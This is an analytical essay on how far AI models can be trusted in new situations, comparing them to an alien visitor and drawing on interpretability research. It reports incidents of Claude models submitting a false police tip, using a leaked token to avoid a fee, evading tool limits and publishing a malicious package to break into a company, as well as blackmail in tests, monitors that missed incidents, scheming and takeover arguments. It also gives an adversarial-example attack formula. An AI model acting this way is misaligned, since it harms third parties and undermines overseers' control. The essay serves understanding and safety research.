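Language models now also work as agents, using web browsers and other software to carry out tasks. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) described four kinds of unintended action by the company's Claude models. The models had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, obtained data that required an access token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Anthropic judged that the real-world effects of these cases were minimal.

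Claude Haiku 4.5 used a web form to send the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The model had been assigned to make up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. On a page about the murder, it wrote that it might have seen someone matching the description near the scene, although the page contained no description. Its instructions ruled out logging in, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms in general. The police found that their website had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to them, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

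Anthropic thinks the model was producing sample content, not trying to mislead anyone. Web forms are very familiar inputs, but the exercise was unusual because it involved inventing tasks on live pages, where a made-up answer reached real people. The gap in the instructions was at least part of the cause, though people would still expect a human assistant with the same instructions to know better.

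Anthropic attributes most of the other actions to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction that blocks a task instead of stopping. In one case Claude Mythos 5, a more capable model, took an access token from a state agency's public dashboard and used it to query a database without paying the fee. This is more likely to have happened because training rewarded finishing tasks without discouraging workarounds enough than because the situation was unfamiliar, since pages that charge for data are common. But "persistence" is only a name for the behaviour, and the incidents alone don't show how training produced it.

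Unfamiliar circumstances played a clearer part in four earlier incidents, which Anthropic analysed in September 2026. In security exercises, Claude had to break into a fictional computer system and retrieve secret data. Claude was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. Anthropic had never tested its models on an exercise that seemed partly simulated and partly real and had no intended solution within its limits. In one run, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used a password or key leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database.

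In July, Anthropic had attributed the first three of these incidents mainly to operational mistakes, because Claude repeatedly described the internet as simulated in its written reasoning. It then reran the models from points in the middle of the incidents and changed the evidence they saw. Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater chance of real harm when the evidence that the situation was real was clearer, but it generally continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of the model that saw the same evidence without the earlier steps were much more likely to interpret it as real. The strange situation therefore can't fully explain the model's behavior, since it could interpret the evidence correctly when it had no task to finish. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards continuing.

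Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, correctly recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional target. The model went ahead much less often when it was given added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The two models therefore seem to have behaved similarly for different reasons, and a developer who saw only the attacks could not have told which correction each model needed.

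Anthropic also searched its training records for the origin of the biased reasoning and found no single root cause. It appeared during reinforcement learning but did not become more frequent as training went on, which is some evidence that training did not directly reward it. Adding more training environments aimed at good behaviour reduced the biased reasoning.

In an earlier case that more closely fits the description of missing training, Claude 4 models sometimes resorted to blackmail in tests. Blockport's *Anthropic: Claude stopped blackmailing engineers after retraining* reports that safety training based on human ratings had worked well for chat but less well when the models acted as agents. Anthropic considered whether later training had rewarded the bad behaviour, but concluded that it came mainly from tendencies the model already had and the safety training had failed to remove.

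The models remained competent in all these incidents, but it is less clear whether the incidents are cases of goal misgeneralisation. The CoinRun researchers knew that their reward was correct, whereas nobody can say exactly what all of a language model's training rewarded. In the September cases, Anthropic also found no sign that Claude had goals beyond the assigned exercises. Claude was still pursuing its assigned task, but without the limits that any reasonable person would have assumed.

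### How much do striking failures prove?

People publish these cases because they are striking, so the cases show that such failures can happen but not how often. Wang and colleagues trained a program specifically to find positions KataGo misjudges. But nearly every ordinary game of Go soon reaches a position no one has seen before, and KataGo still plays it better than any human would. The CoinRun agent kept its skill on levels it had never seen, and the commercial X-ray tool for adults did well on most of the children in its test. Driverless taxis cope with traffic that never repeats exactly, and AI systems have produced computer-checked proofs of theorems no one had proved before.

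A low overall failure rate can hide a high rate in one uncommon situation, so counting successes helps only if they come from comparable situations. Anthropic found its first three security incidents by searching about 141,000 records of exercises in which Claude might have had internet access. The incidents involved six runs, or about one in 23,500. But Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. Those runs were deliberately given internet access and lacked the safeguards of Anthropic's public models. In Anthropic's own simulation of the misconfigured exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models about 30% of the time.

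Published reports also leave out failures that nobody notices. Anthropic's first search missed a set of exercises with internet access, which included one of the four incidents. A wider search of 481 million records found no others as severe, but a Claude model did the detailed review. Some of Anthropic's newer monitors missed the Mythos 5 incident when tested on it, because the model's written reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. The false police tip went unnoticed for about ten weeks. A hospital that never checks its X-ray software against local patients may never learn that the software relies on a shortcut.

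The rarity of a situation that causes failure matters less when someone can create it deliberately. If an X-ray tool fails on one rare kind of patient, the harm depends on how often such patients come in and whether a doctor catches the mistake. But a Go player who knows the encircling trick can use it in every game against KataGo, so the program's excellent record against everyone else is no protection.

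## What does the comparison with an alien mind show?

Many of these failures are surprising because a person with the same record would not fail in the same way. Someone who played Go as well as KataGo would notice that a large ring of stones was about to be captured. A human assistant would not make up a witness statement for the police. These expectations come from long experience with people and may be wrong about another kind of mind. A thought experiment about a visitor from another planet helps show which grounds for trust remain without these expectations.

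### A visitor with a perfect record

Suppose the visitor settles on Earth and offers advice. Over ten years, governments ask it 10,000 questions about crops, bridges and vaccines, and check each answer before acting on it. Every answer is right. Then a cloud of dust drifts between the Earth and the Sun, and harvests fail worldwide. The visitor offers to take charge of the world's food, power and transport until the cloud passes.

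The visitor's ten-year record includes no problem of this kind and no decision made without human review. Until now, people have decided whether to follow its advice, but once it is in charge, nobody will check its decisions. Like a network's test score, its 10,000 successes put an upper bound on the failure rate only for similar questions.

The visitor's record is also consistent with different aims, just as a network's test score is consistent with different learned rules, and nobody understands the visitor's thinking well enough to tell which aim it has. It might care about each human life, or only about the survival of the species. Either aim would lead it to design sound bridges and safe vaccines. But in a worldwide famine, a visitor with the first aim would try to feed everyone, while one with the second might feed a few million healthy young adults and let everyone else starve. This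 could happen without the visitor having deceived anyone, since no one had asked it about such a case.

The visitor may well do no harm, but the record alone gives people no good reason to expect that.

### Why people would sooner trust a human stranger

Now suppose that the adviser is a woman in a distant country who has answered the same 10,000 questions by letter. She has never managed a worldwide famine either, but people would have more reasons to trust her:

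- **Shared nature:** She knows what hunger is like, and she understands without being told that "make the food last" does not mean "reduce the number of people".
- **Track record:** Her past advice was right.
- **Known reasons:** She can explain her plan in terms that people use for their own decisions.
- **Incentives and sanctions:** She would like people to thank her afterwards, and she would rather not go to prison.

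The visitor has the same track record, but incentives and sanctions offer much less assurance. Prison deters people because they hate being locked up, and nobody knows what the visitor would hate. Someone also has to be able to impose the punishment. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who joined Anthropic in late 2025, gave the example of an office worker with a chance to embezzle money. The employer relies partly on the worker's honesty, but also on security checks, the law and the opinion of colleagues. The easier and safer the theft, the more the employer has to rely on honesty alone. A visitor in control of the world's food and power would have little to fear, so people would have to rely almost entirely on its character.

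The visitor can give reasons for its plan, but giving reasons is also behaviour, and people would need to know something about how it thinks to tell whether those are its real reasons. For example, Claude gave a clear and familiar explanation of how it added 36 and 59, but the explanation was wrong.

Promises raise the same difficulty. In *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, part of the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares imagine people making a deal with a young AI they can still shut down. They let it grow into a superintelligence, and in return it agrees to spend a good share of the universe's resources on a future they would like. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the AI to break the deal, partly because, unlike many humans, it probably would not value keeping promises for its own sake. This is a prediction about AI systems that do not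 exist yet. If an alien visitor had kept its word for ten years, that would be some evidence against such a prediction about the visitor. But it had something to lose by breaking its word during those years, and it might have nothing to lose once it was in charge.

Without shared nature and effective sanctions, people have only the visitor's record and whatever they know about how it thinks.

### How shared nature extends a short record

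Shared nature matters most in unfamiliar situations because it lets people use evidence beyond one person's record. The woman has never lived through a famine, but millions of other people have, and historians know a good deal about how they behaved. People can also imagine themselves in her place. This works fairly well because their minds resemble hers. But the visitor is the only one of its kind that anyone has met, and nobody can be confident of imagining its point of view.

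Human abilities also tend to come in familiar combinations. When a person passes a law exam, it is reasonable to assume she can follow a client's story, notice when a document is missing and remember the next day what she was told. Examiners leave these abilities untested because people who pass the exam nearly always have them. The same mark from an AI system is weaker evidence of these abilities, since the system may have achieved it in another way.

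People also tend to learn the same rule from the same examples, because they share much of their inductive bias. A neural network may learn a different rule from those examples. Davide Castelvecchi's *Can We Open the Black Box of AI?* (2016) describes a case from 1991, when Dean Pomerleau, then a graduate student, trained a neural network to steer a Humvee using his own driving as the example, a few minutes at a time. The network drove well until it came to a bridge, where it swerved and Pomerleau had to grab the wheel. He tested its responses to many images and found that it had been using the grass at the roadside to tell which way the road went, and the bridge had no grass. A human pupil who had never seen a bridge would probably have stayed on the road, because pupil and teacher already agree on what a road is.

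People also read one another's faces, voices and hesitations. Many people get nervous when they lie and find it hard to hide. An alien visitor might lie without any such sign, or with a sign that nobody recognises. Chatbots are also trained on human writing and on human ratings of their answers, so a warm, confident manner may reflect raters' preferences more than the answer's reliability.

Human beings are not necessarily safe to put in charge either. People in famines have hoarded food, and people with emergency powers have refused to give them up. But these failures are familiar, so societies have been able to prepare for them. The Roman Republic, for instance, limited emergency dictators to six months in office. No one would know which precautions to take against the visitor.

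### What behaviour can reveal about an unfamiliar mind

The roboticist Hod Lipson used an alien comparison in Castelvecchi's article to explain why neural networks are hard to understand. He imagined an intelligent species whose eyes have receptors for red, green, blue and a fourth colour. Humans would struggle to understand how these aliens see the world, and the aliens would struggle to explain it. Lipson thought computers might have similar difficulty explaining things to humans, and that it might eventually be "like explaining Shakespeare to a dog".

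The comparison is about concepts, so it applies even to an alien with entirely friendly aims. The computer scientist Andrea Vedaldi described a medical version to Castelvecchi. A network trained on old mammograms might learn to recognise a sign of future breast cancer that no doctor knows about. It could then accurately warn a woman whose tissue looks healthy, and she would have to decide whether to have preventive surgery without knowing what the risk factor was.

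Scientists can learn about a sense they do not share. Many birds have a fourth type of colour receptor, which in some species responds to ultraviolet light. Biologists can measure which wavelengths it responds to and predict which feathers will look different to a bird, even though they can't see the difference themselves. So although Lipson's alien would be hard to understand from conversation alone, the right instruments would make it much easier.

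Philosophers have studied how much an observer can learn without such instruments. In *Word and Object* (1960), W. V. Quine imagined a linguist translating a language no outsider knows, a task he called radical translation. A rabbit runs past, and a speaker says "gavagai". The linguist writes down "rabbit", but the word could also mean "attached part of a rabbit" or "brief stage in a rabbit's life", because all three are present at once. The linguist could point and ask whether this is the same gavagai as before, but would first have to translate "same", and could adjust that translation to suit any of the three meanings. Quine concluded that two complete translation manuals could fit everything the speakers are disposed to say and still give their sentences different meanings.

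This conclusion threatens trust less than it may seem to. Quine's rival manuals agree on what the speakers would say in every situation, including those that never arise. If two theories of the visitor agreed on everything it would do, including in the famine, people could rely on the visitor without knowing which theory was true. The problem is that they have seen only what it did in ordinary years, and theories that fit those years equally well can make different predictions about the famine.

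In *Radical Interpretation* (1973), Donald Davidson explained why an interpreter has to begin with an assumption. What someone says depends on both what the words mean and what the speaker believes, so an interpreter who knows neither can't work out either one from the utterance alone. Actions pose a similar problem. If the visitor opens the left of two doors, it may want the gold and think the gold is behind that door, or it may want to avoid the gold and think the gold is behind the other. Davidson's solution, the principle of charity, was for the interpreter to assume that the speaker's beliefs are mostly true by the interpreter's own standards, and to work out the meanings from there.

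Davidson thought that interpreters must treat most of a creature's beliefs as true, because if nearly all of them seemed false, there would be no good reason to say that it had beliefs at all. This counts against the idea of a mind that is alien in every respect. An alien visitor that gives correct advice about bridges and vaccines must agree with people about an enormous number of things. But it can still differ from them in how it weighs a single life against the survival of the species, and people would have few chances to notice this in ordinary years. They need to find out whether the visitor shares their priorities, so they cannot simply assume that it does.

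David Lewis gave the interpreter much more information in a 1974 paper with the same title as Davidson's. Lewis's interpreter knows every physical fact about a man called Karl and has to work out what Karl believes, wants and means. The interpreter uses a general theory of persons, which describes how beliefs and desires normally relate to experience and action. Lewis's form of charity allows Karl to be wrong, as long as his beliefs and desires make sense for someone with his life history.

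Engineers are in a similar position with a trained network. They can read all its weights and may have detailed records of its training. But they have no general theory of networks that would let them use these facts to predict what a network will do, as a theory of persons helps predict what Karl will do.

### Are people any less opaque?

Mark Bailey's article *How Can We Trust AI If We Don't Know How It Works* (2023) opens with the claim that "there are alien minds among us". Bailey argues that to trust others, people must be able to predict what they will do and expect them to act as they should. People can largely predict one another because they share human experience. Bailey writes that an AI system with trillions of adjustable numbers cannot explain why it swerved or failed to swerve when a child ran into the road, and that it does not adjust its behaviour to ethical norms as people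 do. Bailey concludes that AI fundamentally lacks the qualities that would make it trustworthy.

Stephen Downes replied with a parody, *Why humans can't trust humans* (2023), which repeats the article almost word for word with "humans" in place of "AI". Much of it still makes sense. Human brains also have trillions of connections, no one can look inside a driver's head to see why she swerved, and the reasons she gives afterwards may be rationalisations. Pierre Baldi, a machine-learning researcher, had already told Castelvecchi in 2016 that people trust their brains all the time and "have no idea" how they work.

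The parody shows that opacity alone cannot make a system untrustworthy. If it did, nobody could trust anyone. But replacing AI with other humans fails at the sentence about shared experience. Bailey wrote that humans are largely predictable to one another and that this does not extend to AI. In Downes's version, "some humans" are largely predictable to other humans, but this does not extend to "other humans". Downes had to add "some", and the sentence is still hard to believe, because strangers predict one another well enough to drive in opposite directions at high speed with only a painted line between them.

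Bailey's conclusion is also too strong. A long test record can show that an opaque system is very predictable in situations like those tested, even without any shared experience. Since 2023, chatbots have also come to give reasons for their answers readily, though it is difficult to tell whether those reasons are accurate.

John Zerilli, Alistair Knott and colleagues developed the objection more fully in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019). They reviewed evidence that human decisions are often opaque, and warned that regulators may be holding algorithms to a standard that people could not meet. When people justify a decision, they usually cite their beliefs and goals rather than their neurons. Zerilli and colleagues argue that explanations of an algorithm's decisions should be given at a similar level.

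It would be unfair to reject a well-tested X-ray tool merely because it is opaque while accepting a radiologist whose judgement is just as hard to explain. In unfamiliar situations, though, it can be reasonable to demand different things of people and AI systems, because the evidence about them is different. "She slowed down because she was worried about the child" explains one decision and also helps predict how she would drive near other children and on other roads, because people know how human worry works. A similar sentence about a self-driving car supports such predictions only if someone has shown that the car's internal state behaves like worry in new cases.

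People do trust some minds that are not human. Carlsmith points out that people understand dogs, as they do each other, mainly by watching behaviour. A blind person can trust a guide dog to stop at a kerb without knowing how its brain works. Trainers have worked with thousands of dogs, and dogs share some of our nature, including hunger, fear and attachment. People also trust the dog with only a limited set of tasks.

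### Bob and the gun

Carlsmith gives an example of justified trust in a situation that has never come up. His friend Bob has never had a gun and a chance to shoot him. Carlsmith can be confident that Bob would not shoot him if handed a gun, even without a brain scan or a theory of how Bob's brain works.

The example refutes the claim that nobody can trust an opaque mind in a new situation. But Carlsmith's confidence comes from more than Bob's past behaviour. Carlsmith also mentions general knowledge of human behaviour, some insight people get from their own thoughts and feelings, and Bob's wish to stay out of prison. Even someone who had never met Bob could safely bet that he would not shoot a friend for no reason, because he is human. Ten years of equally friendly conversation with the alien visitor would not support the same bet, since all these other grounds would be missing.

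Another of Carlsmith's comparisons, in *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025), shows that even trust in a friend depends on the friend's mind staying roughly the same. In one case, a very kind person gets a chance to kill someone and steal their money. In the other, the same person first takes a new drug that greatly increases intelligence. Carlsmith finds the first case easier to predict, because the drug might change the person's psychology in unexpected ways. In a later talk, Carlsmith applied this to an imaginary computer copy of a human brain, saying that its operators should get to know it well before giving it an important job and should not enhance its intelligence at the same time. For the same reason, an AI model's record may be a poor guide to an upgraded version sold under the same name.

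Carlsmith also mentions the first crewed Moon landing, which succeeded on the first attempt. The spacecraft had no human nature, but engineers understood how it worked and had tested its parts and many stages of the journey beforehand. Understanding a mechanism can therefore partly replace the shared human nature in Bob's case, by helping people predict an untested case from tested ones.

### What people can do with a model that they can't do with a visitor

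The comparison also leaves out some of the evidence that developers have. They can copy a model, run it thousands of times in the same situation and change one detail to see what difference it makes, whereas no one could rerun the famine to see how the visitor would respond to a change. Anthropic reran its models in this way after the security incidents.

Carlsmith argues that such experiments could give people a better behavioural science of AI than they have of humans. Experiments on people are slow, expensive and limited by ethics, while a computer can test a model day and night. Carlsmith imagines a button that summarises how a model behaves across every input that is safe and available to test. Researchers could press it after each change to the training to see how the change affects behaviour. They can also look inside the model and alter what they find, but they don't have permission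 to do this to Bob.

Despite these advantages, the button would cover only situations that someone can build and judge. Copies are also a poor substitute for a population, because a thousand identical copies of a model provide repeated evidence about one mind, while a thousand people who survived a famine provide evidence about many. Retraining the model from different random seeds gives more variety, as it did with BERT.

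A model may also be less foreign than an alien, since developers train language models on vast amounts of human writing. And a mind can be strange without being dangerous. Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), draws a comparison with image classifiers, which make some mistakes no person would make but still work well enough for many practical uses, including on some unfamiliar pictures. A model that behaves strangely on some inputs may not do so on the inputs that matter, and even if it does, the result need not be catastrophic. Carlsmith nevertheless accepts that less human-like motives are harder for people to predict in new cases.

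How much harm an alien mind's values could do depends largely on its role. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligent AI with alien aims would take over and remake the world in a way that humans would find worthless. Carlsmith replies that this argument concerns an AI that pursues its own long-term goals without limit. Developers could instead aim for one that follows instructions and refuses to seize power, and its other motives would not have to match human ones so exactly. In the thought experiment, values that would be disastrous in a ruler might do little harm in an adviser whom people can still overrule. People could turn down the visitor's offer and keep asking for its advice, as long as they had time to check it.

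### Two standards of understanding

Carlsmith distinguishes two standards for deciding whether people understand an AI well enough to give it a dangerous opportunity. The relative standard requires them to understand its motives at least as well as they could understand those of a human in the same position. The absolute standard requires them to understand the AI well enough for the result to be safe. Carlsmith holds that the absolute standard is the one that ultimately matters.

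People could meet the relative standard and still be unsafe. If years of experiments taught them as much about the visitor as they know about the woman who wrote the letters, they would have no special reason to fear it as an alien. But they would still have to decide whether to give anyone unchecked control of the world's food. Carlsmith would not want to give a human the option of taking over the world either. If the woman should not have that power, understanding the visitor equally well is not enough reason to give it to the visitor.

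Carlsmith suspects that the relative standard may not be very hard to reach for an AI of roughly human ability, since developers can test it far more thoroughly than anyone tests a person. For an AI more capable than any human, the fair comparison would be an equally capable human, but no such human exists. Carlsmith is making a judgement about future research, and today's tests still have large gaps, as Anthropic's security incidents showed.

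Conversely, a system could meet the absolute standard without meeting the relative one. A hospital may know much less about how its X-ray software works than about how its radiologists think, and still use the software safely to decide which images a radiologist should read first. If a radiologist soon reads every image anyway, the worst likely result of a mistake is a delay. The hospital needs much stronger evidence about what the software will do with an image unlike any in its tests if it lets the software send patients home without anyone checking.

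## How alien are today's AI models?

An AI model could be alien in three ways. Its concepts may divide up the world differently from people's. Its mechanisms may combine concepts in steps that no person would take. Its motives, meaning whatever determines which of its possible actions it takes, may differ from those of a human in the same position. A model can be alien in only one of these ways. A pocket calculator adds in binary, as few people do, but it works on numbers that everyone understands and has no motives. Swindlers have the same concepts as their victims and much the same kind of brain, and are dangerous only because of their motives.

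### Which concepts do models share with people?

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a vast collection of human writing, a stage called pre-training. A model can predict a story about a quarrel more accurately if it represents who is angry with whom. Carlsmith argues that models therefore acquire human concepts such as honesty and helpfulness before developers start training them to behave well.

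Interpretability research gives this some support. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, point to features for sycophancy, secrecy and sarcasm that activate strongly when a model reads text by people who show those traits. When researchers injected these features into a model's internal activity, the model's replies showed the same traits. This is stronger evidence than a successful probe, because it shows that the features affect behaviour. But researchers can name a feature more easily if they recognise it, so the named features probably make models look more human than they are. Carlsmith acknowledges this bias.

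AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's chess program, learned by playing against itself, without seeing human games. Been Kim, a researcher at the company, tried to teach some of its concepts to chess grandmasters by giving them positions to solve instead of explanations in words. The grandmasters got better at solving them, and their comments suggested that they partly understood the ideas, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026). So people can at least partly learn concepts that no person taught the machine. Mario Krenn, who studies the use of AI in physics, still expects computers to soon produce solutions that physicists cannot understand, though he thinks other tools might break these into manageable pieces.

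Image classifiers provide clearer evidence that AI models can use concepts foreign to people. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy altered a photograph that a network had labelled a panda with 57.7% confidence. The changes were too small for people to notice, but the network labelled the altered photograph a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. Researchers call such an input an adversarial example.

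The method resembles training in reverse. The attack leaves the weights alone and calculates how the loss L would change with each brightness value in the image x. It then moves every value by a tiny step ε in the direction that raises the loss:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L).

Here ∇L is the list of slopes, one for each brightness value, and "sign" keeps only whether each slope is positive or negative.

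The steps are tiny, but a colour image 224 pixels square has 150,528 brightness values to change. If ε is 0.007 and every step pushes a weighted sum the same way, the sum shifts by about 1,054 times the average size of a weight. Random noise of the same strength mostly cancels out, and if the weights are similar in size, it typically shifts the sum by only about three times that size.

Andrew Ilyas and colleagues showed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that the faint patterns that fool image classifiers can be real regularities that people do not normally use. They altered a picture of a dog, for example, until a network classified it as a cat, and then labelled it "cat". They did this for a whole training set, so most of the labels looked wrong to a person. A new network trained only on these pictures still classified well over half of ordinary test photographs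 correctly, in a task with ten categories. The patterns that fooled the first network must therefore also occur in real pictures of cats.

People are somewhat sensitive to such patterns too. Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues (2023) showed volunteers two slightly altered versions of a picture and asked which looked more like a cat. More often than chance would predict, the volunteers chose the version altered to look like a cat to a network. Still, nobody would mistake the panda for a gibbon. This difference between people and networks seldom matters with ordinary photographs, but it matters a great deal when someone sets out to exploit it, as with the encircling trick in Go.

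### Readable neurons and odd methods

A neuron is a unit in a network that combines its inputs into one number, its activation, and passes this on. For years, researchers thought that most neurons mixed unrelated concepts. The best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image classifier, that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same neuron. If that were generally true, the network's basic units would not match human categories.

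Nick Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) that researchers misread this evidence. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped find some of the original examples. The cat-and-car neuron was responding to a V shape that cats and cars share, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Researcher's Claim* (2026). Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer had been easy to interpret, but 99–100% were after Cammarata updated the model's architecture with later improvements and retrained it at the same size on the same data.

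Cammarata also examined Qwen3-32B, an open language model, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. In preliminary checks, roughly 90% of these had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. Many of the apparent mixtures seem to come from a single job that expanded during training. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

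The 90% figure depends on what counts as one job, as Cammarata says. Predicting a neuron's behavior from a description is a firmer test. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents describe neurons in a newer Qwen model. Another model used the descriptions to predict whether a neuron would fire on a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. This comparison is fairly easy, since most random text is unrelated to a given neuron's topic, such as Colorado. In a harder test, the researchers disabled a neuron and replaced its strong activations with values simulated from its description. This restored 73% of the performance that such a replacement could restore. The researchers acknowledge that some neurons do mix meanings.

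A neuron can also have a clear function that no person would have thought of. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what neurons add to a model's output as well as what makes them fire. One neuron in a Llama model helps produce the word "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. Someone who knew of both would hardly think of them as related. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at the same time in about 1% or fewer of the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled.

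These results make it less likely that the basic units of language models are meaningless jumbles, but they show much less about how the units work together. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with neurons as with the features of a sparse autoencoder. This is useful for tracing circuits, though a sparse description can still be long. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons must stay active for each token (a word or part of a word) in 23 open models to keep loss from rising by more than 2.9%. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number needed grew about twentyfold, so a person would have to follow far more parts at once to understand the larger model.

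Other researchers doubt that the outlook has changed much. Newsroom America reports that Chris Potts of Stanford considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thinks researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of leading models. Contrary evidence also comes from AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that explanations based on its neurons are less complete and harder to understand than those based on principal components, which are patterns of activity spread across many neurons. That result may not apply to current language models, whose architecture is very different.

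A model can combine familiar concepts in an unfamiliar method. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, it used the approximate size of the sum and its last digit. People sometimes do this to check a bill. Carrying the one works for numbers of any length, but this method needs a proportionally more precise estimate as the numbers get longer. If the last digit is 5, the estimate has to be within 5 of the true answer to pick out 95 rather than 85 or 105. With seven-digit numbers, it would still have to be within 5, even though the sum could be several million. A model that relied only on the estimate and the last digit could therefore be perfect on short sums and fail on long ones, although each part of its method was easy to understand.

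Models' written reasoning often makes them look familiar, but it shows only part of how they work. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Written reasoning can also be very odd. When OpenAI and Apollo Research studied scheming, one model's reasoning kept returning to fragments such as "they parted illusions". Carlsmith finds these passages creepy and suggestive of an alien mind, but says how to interpret them is an open question. The strange wording could come from strange motives, or from training that rewarded the final answer without keeping the reasoning readable.

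### The assistant as a character

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic propose the persona selection model, in which a chatbot's motives are largely human in origin. To predict stories, speeches and online arguments, a language model has to learn what many kinds of people and fictional characters would say next. Developers then train it to write good replies as the assistant in conversations with a user. In a shorter version of the account, Anthropic calls the model's performance as the assistant before this later training "pure roleplay". According to the persona selection model, the later training mostly refines the assistant character, whose traits then largely explain the chatbot's behaviour.

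The account explains some behaviour that developers had no reason to reward. When someone asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". Another Claude model, running a vending machine, promised to deliver a customer's order in person and said it was wearing a blazer and tie. When researchers wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's private reasoning, using words about not revealing a secret goal, the model continued with a plan to make paperclips, the standard example in writing about AI takeover. Nothing obvious in its training would have made paperclips attractive, so the model probably borrowed the goal from stories about AI.

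The paperclip case also shows that a character made from human writing is not necessarily safe. Models learn from texts about fraudsters and murderous robots as well as saints and helpful librarians. If the account is right, people can use their knowledge of human character to predict how a chatbot will behave, as long as they know which character it is playing.

Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete the account is. In one view, the network only simulates the assistant, as a computer runs a program, and has no aims of its own. In another, the network has hidden aims and plays the assistant to further them. People sometimes draw the second view as a shoggoth, a tentacled monster from horror fiction, holding up a friendly mask. Under either view, a user could have pleasant conversations with the assistant for a long time.

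### Emergent misalignment

Jan Betley and colleagues first reported emergent misalignment in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and receives code with a security flaw that the reply never mentions. The examples contain nothing about AI's relation to humanity. The researchers then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to code.

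About 20% of the fine-tuned model's answers to eight questions the researchers selected were misaligned. Some said that AI should enslave humans, and others gave users harmful advice. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. Eight selected questions can't establish how often the model would misbehave in ordinary use, but the contrast is large. When the researchers trained a model on insecure code that the user had explicitly requested for a computer security class, its answers to the unrelated questions were almost never misaligned.

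A model that learned to write unsafe code and then started calling for the enslavement of humanity looks alien at first. A programmer who picked up the same coding habit would not normally call for this, and nobody taught the model any connection between the two.

Marks and colleagues interpret it the opposite way. They argue that training on an example makes the assistant more like the sort of character who would give that reply. Someone who secretly puts flaws into a stranger's program is more likely than most people to be malicious, so the training makes a malicious character more likely, whereas someone who supplies flawed code for a class is only being helpful. This explains why nearly the same code had such different effects, and it also fits a stranger case. A person who uses archaic names for birds probably lives in the nineteenth century, and when researchers trained a model to use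 those names, it stated that the United States had 38 states, as the country did in the late 1870s.

Evidence from inside models also supports this view. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared neurons in fine-tuned models, including some with emergent misalignment, with the same neurons before fine-tuning and concluded that fine-tuning reuses functions the neurons already had from pre-training. This agrees with the earlier finding by Zhang and colleagues that a model's activity before fine-tuning helps predict its alignment scores afterwards.

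The persona reading is plausible, but most of its support comes from explaining results that researchers already had. On the selected questions, the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave a decent answer four times out of five, which a malicious person would rarely do. Marks and colleagues can reply that the training raises the odds of several characters at once, some malicious and some merely sarcastic, but that explanation would fit almost any mixture of good and bad answers. The persona reading would have stronger support if researchers could use it to predict which narrow training would cause broad misbehaviour, and of what kind.

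### Do strange motives lead to catastrophe?

Yudkowsky and Soares claim that training rewards behaviour and keeps whatever inner drives produce it. They expect a tangle of drives, few of which match what the developers wanted. They think at least one is likely to be open-ended, meaning that the AI could always satisfy it a little better with more matter and energy. An AI with such a drive would have a reason to take over the world if it could, and the world that best satisfied its drives would have almost no value for people. They often compare training with natural selection, which shaped humans to pass on their genes but did not make them care about genetic success for its own sake.

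Carlsmith thinks the comparison misses an important difference between natural selection and AI training. Natural selection could not have made early humans want "inclusive genetic fitness", because they had no such concept, whereas language models have a concept of honesty before developers train them to be honest, so training can build on it. A model can still understand honesty without caring about it, and Carlsmith considers it quite plausible that current models' motives would seem very strange to people who really understood them.

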